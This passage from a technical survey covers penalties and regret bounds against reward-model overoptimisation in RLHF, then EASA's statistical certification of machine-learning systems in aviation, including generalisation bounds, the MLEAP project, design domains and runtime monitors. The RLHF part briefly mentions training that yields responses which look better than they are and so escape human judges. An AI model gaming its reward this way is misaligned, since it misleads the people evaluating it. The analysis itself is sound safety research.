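with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. If scores range from 0 to R, λ is at least −β, and the density ratio is at most 1 + R/β. The table compares the two penalties for a response that has a base probability of one in a million and gets the top score when all others get zero.

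| R/β | Largest density ratio, KL | Share of outputs, KL, % | Largest density ratio, chi-squared | Share of outputs, chi-squared, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 0.015 | 6 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 2.2 | 11 | 0.0011 |
| 20 | 485 million | 99.8 | 21 | 0.0021 |

The same β does not produce the same amount of optimisation under both penalties. The chi-squared penalty would limit the probability of a rare response just as strongly if the response were truly excellent.

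This penalty gives a regret bound that does not depend on how far the optimised policy has moved. C* is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy, and Ĉ is the coverage coefficient of the optimised policy.

1. The optimised policy has the highest penalised score, so its ordinary score is below that of the comparison policy by at most β(C* − Ĉ)/2.
2. The reward model underrates the comparison policy by at most ε√C* and overrates the optimised policy by at most ε√Ĉ.
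3. Regret is therefore at most ε√C* + βC*/2 + (ε√Ĉ − βĈ/2), and the expression in brackets never exceeds ε²/(2β), however large Ĉ is.

Setting β = ε/√C* gives a bound of 2ε√C*, which is 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 when ε = 0.01 and C* = 16. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, and best-of-n generally does not come within a constant factor of it.

Huang and her co-authors describe the penalty as *pessimism*, which means judging a policy by the least favourable rewards consistent with the data. Zhu and colleagues had already shown that, for linear rewards, pessimism can succeed where a policy trained on the fitted scores fails. Such guarantees need coverage, meaning that they only compare the policy with alternatives whose responses the base policy already produces fairly often. If a comparison policy always gives a response that the base policy gives one time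 in a million, C* is 1,000,000 and the bound is 20, which is vacuous. The best β also depends on ε and C*, which a team usually does not know.

The 2024 paper applies the idea to direct training on comparisons and includes the cost of learning from a finite sample. Up to a constant, Huang and colleagues bound regret by

V e^(2R) √( C* ln(|Π|/δ) / n )

where n is now the number of comparisons, |Π| the number of policies considered, and V a limit on the score differences that those policies imply. They assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the class contains the best penalised policy. Suppose R = 1, V = 2, C* = 16 and each policy takes 65,536 bits to describe, like the linear head in the earlier examples. With 100,000 comparisons, the formula gives about 40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

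The 2025 paper instead applies the penalty when selecting among responses. The algorithm estimates λ from a batch of candidates and accepts each one with a probability proportional to its target density ratio. Adding candidates does not weaken the guarantee, because β alone controls how far selection can shift the distribution of responses.

In one test, best-of-8,192 selection with a weak reward model reduced the Phi-3-Mini language model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.6 per cent. The pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 per cent, but the uncertainty was about as large as the gain. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n was slightly ahead on the same problems. Many differences across tasks were not statistically significant, and the comparison favoured the pessimistic method because the researchers tuned β but kept n fixed.

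### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

Another approach is to correct the reward model instead of restraining the policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the fact that a reward model of limited size cannot match people's preferences everywhere. Even with unlimited comparisons from the initial policy, training would produce the reward model that best fits that policy's responses, and this model may fit a later policy's responses poorly.

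Their method refits the reward model to the old comparisons and weights each one by the product of the two responses' density ratios. If no weight exceeds W and no single loss exceeds B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss under the current policy ≤ best possible loss in the class + 4W × complexity + W B √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n )

The complexity is the Rademacher complexity of the score differences. With 100,000 comparisons, δ = 0.05 and scores that differ by at most 2, the last term stays below 0.1 only if W is at most 5.5. Guessing, for comparison, has a loss of 0.69. W grows quickly with response length. If every token in two 50-token responses becomes 2 per cent more likely, the weight is 7.2, which is above that limit.

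Such weights vary too much to be practical, so in their language-model experiments Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 and adjusted them further to reduce their variance. Raising a weight of one million to that power gives about 1.014, so most comparisons count almost equally. They also refitted the reward model only once or twice during training, not after every update. The theorem does not cover either change.

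The method did improve the policies. On a summarisation task with a small language model, and with another reward model as the judge, its summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning. But it also measures the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the initial one. In a separate set of single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, while the full method reached 71.7 per cent. Much of the gain may therefore come from letting the policy move further from the initial one. The clearest evidence for the weighting itself comes from a two-dimensional toy problem with unflattened weights, where the method came close to the best policy and ordinary training stalled.

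A team can avoid the weights by collecting fresh comparisons from the current policy, because W is then 1. Ackermann and colleagues reject this option as costly and slow. If a team can afford it, the bounds for held-out data apply again at each stage, provided the team tests the reward model on the new comparisons before training on them. With ten stages and 10,000 comparisons per stage, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.6 percentage points that holds for all ten tests together at δ = 0.05.

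Each test covers only the policy that produced the comparisons, not the policy that the next stage of training will produce. If no response can become more than twice as likely in one stage, the share of overrated responses can at most double before the next test. Without new tests, ten such stages could multiply that share by up to 1,024.

### What a team would need to know

To certify the final policy through its reward model, a team would need a limit on the size of the score errors, including those on rare responses. Pairwise error does not provide this limit. The team would also need a limit on the policy's coverage coefficient. The team can calculate the density ratio for any response from the two models' token probabilities, but an average over sampled responses can miss rare ones with very large ratios.

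Even when the coefficient C is known, it may be too large for the bound to be useful. By Jensen's inequality, C is at least e^K for a policy with KL divergence K, so at 10 nats it is at least 22,000. Keeping the bound ε√C on the average score error below 0.1 would then require an ε below 0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A direct test of the finished policy needs neither quantity. If people judge the frozen policy's responses to new prompts from deployment, the exact binomial limit applies to the policy itself, regardless of the reward model's errors. People may still miss some of the harm if training has produced responses that look better than they are.

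## How aviation regulators have treated generalisation bounds

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment, accepts bounds computed on test data. Ordinary software is certified by tracing each part of the code back to a requirement. This doesn't work for a neural network, because nobody writes its weights to meet particular requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report by EASA and the company Daedalean, according to which "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". EASA therefore wanted statistical evidence that a trained model would perform in flight as it had during development.

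### From the Daedalean reports to Objective LM-04

EASA and Daedalean worked together on two reports about assurance for neural networks. The first, from 2020, discussed generalisation bounds, and the joint work included a camera-based landing guidance system. The second, *CoDANN II* (2021), examined a system that detects other aircraft and added material on unfamiliar inputs, runtime monitoring and uncertainty estimates.

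In March 2024 EASA set out what it expected of applicants in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. The paper is not binding, but EASA can apply it to individual certification projects and intended it as a basis for later rules. In Objective LM-04, EASA asks applicants to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" and gives the short form of the VC bound as an example. For a network with the capacity assumed earlier for ResNet-50, that bound would require about 18 billion labelled images.

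Citing the 2020 report, EASA concluded that bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too large unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. It left open the possibility of sharper bounds and mentioned compression as one route. In the meantime, it lets applicants use bounds from the testing phase that do not depend on the model's complexity, though it notes that these require a large test set as well as the training data.

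LM-04 belongs to the planning stage, before training starts, but a test-phase bound needs a finished model. An applicant can partly resolve this mismatch by committing to a margin in advance, because the margin in Hoeffding's bound depends only on the number of tests and δ. With 10,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the applicant could promise a margin of 1.2 percentage points before choosing an architecture. The test error, to which this margin is added, would still be unknown until the test.

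Several other objectives help ensure that the result applies to the model in service. The test set must share no data points with the training or validation data, and EASA warns that changing the model after a failed test may require a new test set. Applicants must assess the effects of pruning, quantisation and conversion to the aircraft's hardware. EASA does not accept models that continue to learn in operation.

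### Checking a bound against test data

Under objective LM-14, applicants should verify the bounds from LM-04 on the test set. This check can expose a bound that is too low. If an applicant claims a gap of at most 2 points but measures a gap of 8 on a large test set, something is wrong with the theorem, its assumptions or the calculation.

Passing the check is much weaker evidence. A vacuous bound always passes, and an invalid one may pass too. Than and Phan's limits for 30 ImageNet networks were all above the measured errors, although their theorem is false. The check also adds nothing if the applicant computed the bound from the same test set, since an upper limit on the error is never below the error measured on the data used to compute it. A second test set would provide a real check, but the applicant could get a tighter limit by combining the two sets.

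EASA also defines the generalisation gap as the difference between the error seen in development and the error in operation. The bounds it cites limit that difference only if inputs in operation come from the same distribution as the sample. A bound therefore covers only part of what the objective requires, and the rest has to be justified under other objectives.

### The MLEAP project

EASA expected a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to refine its advice on LM-04 and LM-14. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) covers three use cases:

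- *Speech recognition for air traffic control*, with a target word error rate of 10 per cent whatever the noise, accent or speed of speech.
- *Visual inspection* of aircraft for dents and lightning damage, with a target accuracy of 95 per cent.
- *ACAS Xu*, a collision-avoidance system for drones, where the network should completely reproduce a set of lookup tables.

The researchers first compared selected bounds on small models and data sets, then applied them to the aviation tasks. The bounds behaved differently across architectures, so conclusions about one method did not carry over to another. The MLEAP Consortium reports in its executive summary that bounds for moderately sized networks could be precise, but those for deep networks were inconclusive. It also warns that some norm-based measures are negatively correlated with generalisation, in line with the large ranking studies.

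The usefulness of a precise bound for a moderate network depends partly on how much data is available. If a two-label network had a VC dimension of 13,000, the short form would require about 9.5 million examples to limit the gap to 0.1. Engineers can generate that many simulated aircraft encounters, but they cannot collect as many labelled photographs of dents.

The three targets also need different kinds of evidence. For visual inspection, suppose the target means finding 95 per cent of damaged spots. An exact binomial test on 1,000 independent damaged spots would support it at δ = 0.05 if the model missed no more than 38. But the target is an average over all damage, and the MLEAP researchers ask how the remaining 5 per cent of errors are distributed. If lightning strikes made up 4 per cent of the damage, a model could miss all of them and still meet the target. Testing lightning damage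 separately against the same target would take at least 59 examples, all of them detected.

The speech target is stricter because it applies regardless of accent, noise and speed. Suppose a team measures the average word error rate per recording, capped at 100 per cent because inserted words can push it higher. If the measured average is 8 per cent, the team needs about 3,750 independent recordings to show by Hoeffding's inequality that the true average is below 10 per cent. Four accents, three noise levels and three speeds make 36 combinations, and certifying all of them together takes about 296,000 recordings if the measured average is 8 per cent in each. Recordings of the same controller are not independent, so the number of speakers matters too.

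ACAS Xu may not need a generalisation bound for its main requirement, because its lookup tables are finite and a team can compare the network with every entry. This comparison does not cover inputs between entries and cannot reveal mistakes in the tables. The project also tried two ways of handling unbalanced data for this task, but neither clearly improved generalisation.

The MLEAP researchers conclude that bounds alone cannot guarantee performance, because they rest on assumptions about data quality. They recommend supplementing the bounds with hypothesis tests, simulation of different scenarios, conformal prediction and error analysis. They also advise choosing metrics that reflect the needs of the whole system, because good accuracy may not indicate operational value.

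### Proposals since 2024

EASA began turning the guidance into regulation with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out continuous learning in safety-related systems. Limiting criticality lowers the reliability that applicants have to demonstrate, and ruling out continuous learning ensures that the model in service remains the one that was tested.

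On 3 June 2026 the agency released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation in which a person may not be present (EASA, 2026). Consultation ran until 12 August.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), an August paper on certifying neural networks, still lists quantifiable generalisation bounds among EASA's requirements. It argues that statistical testing alone cannot meet those requirements, because no finite test set can certify correct behaviour throughout a large input space.

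For a conference of civil aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested questions that regulators could ask applicants. One was how the applicant verifies that a model meets its generalisation and robustness properties, but the question did not prescribe a bound. EASA still described the 2025 notice as a proposal then, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains.

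The US Federal Aviation Administration has also issued initial guidance on AI, and the standards organisation EUROCAE aims to finish ED-324, a standard for AI in aviation, in December 2026. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes statistical certification for AI risk regulation more generally. It argues that formal verification becomes intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons, leaving statistical evidence as the main option for them.

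### The operational design domain in place of i.i.d. data

Aviation guidance addresses the i.i.d. assumption largely through the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which an AI component is supposed to work. For a landing camera, these might include visibility, time of day, approach angle and runway type. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the new concept paper, explains that EASA treats the ODD as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can show that an output occurred within the declared conditions even though they cannot trace it to a rule.

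An operational design domain (ODD) specifies which conditions may occur, but not how often. A classifier that does badly in haze will therefore have a higher error rate at an airport where haze is common than on a test set where it is rare, even though every image lies within the ODD.

One remedy is to divide the domain into cells and test each one. If the error is below 1 per cent in every cell, it is below 1 per cent for any mixture of them. The i.i.d. assumption then only has to hold within each cell. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA wants evidence of no safety gaps in the operational design domain (ODD) and suggests dividing it into hypercubes. The paper adds that providing this evidence becomes a major engineering problem as the number of dimensions grows.

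Dividing ten conditions into five ranges each gives about 9.8 million combinations, or cells. Certifying at δ = 0.05 that the error is below 1 per cent in every cell simultaneously takes about 1,900 failure-free tests per cell, or nearly 19 billion in total. Merging cells reduces the total, but a merged cell may meet the 1 per cent limit even if the model fails in a small region of it.

Good coverage can also conflict with random sampling. EASA prefers real test data, with synthetic examples added where appropriate, such as at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. A test set with extra rare cases is better for finding faults, but its overall error rate no longer estimates the error rate in operation. The applicant would have to compute separate error bounds for ordinary and rare cases and weight them by how often each occurs in flight.

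Representativeness checks are supposed to show that the sample resembles the data encountered in operation. The MLEAP researchers reviewed over 80 references and identified more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness. None of the tools they tested could isolate even a subset of those factors. The tools gave some useful information about tables and images, but not about numerical representations of speech, and all required expert interpretation. They can reveal conditions missing from the sample, but they do not provide the limit on density ratios or joint error that a distribution-shift theorem requires.

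According to the same blog post, the new concept paper also allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real operations to gather data. These data are closer to a sample from deployment than any collected in a laboratory. They still cover only the routes and seasons flown, and the inputs may change once pilots start acting on the system's outputs.

### Required failure rates and runtime monitoring

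Certification practice for large aeroplanes sets a different limit for each severity of failure. The table applies the rule of three to those limits, assuming independent hours and 95 per cent confidence. The last column is for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

| Severity of failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
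| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

The targets in the MLEAP use cases are error rates of 5 and 10 per cent per item. They cannot be compared directly with the limits in the table, because one wrong output does not necessarily cause a system to fail. Under the 2024 guidance, applicants use the measured test performance in the safety assessment of the whole system, which can include filters, other sensors and a human pilot.

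For instance, a landing system might ignore a detection unless five successive images support it. If each image had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false detection, the probability of five in a row would be one in 10 billion. But images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so whatever misled the network in the first may well mislead it in the next four. The probability of five in a row could then be close to 1 per cent, and a test on separate images would not reveal the difference.

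Runtime monitoring is meant to catch problems that testing missed. A monitor may reject images unlike the training data, compare the network's output with another sensor's, or look for gradual changes in the inputs. EASA's questions for regulators include how an operator will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment. A monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs resembles a PQ learner but has no comparable error guarantee unless someone proves one. It also cannot detect the network's mistakes on inputs that look ordinary.

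Adding a monitor can make a system much safer without making its safety much easier to certify. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error on one landing in 1,000, and its monitor misses one in 1,000 of those errors. Together they fail on one landing in a million. To certify the monitor's miss rate, a team would need to see it catch about 3,000 real errors without missing any, and the network would take about 3 million landings to make that many. Testing the complete system would take about as many landings, all without a failure. The team could create artificial errors to save time, but the bound on the miss rate would then apply only to artificial errors, and real ones may be harder to catch.
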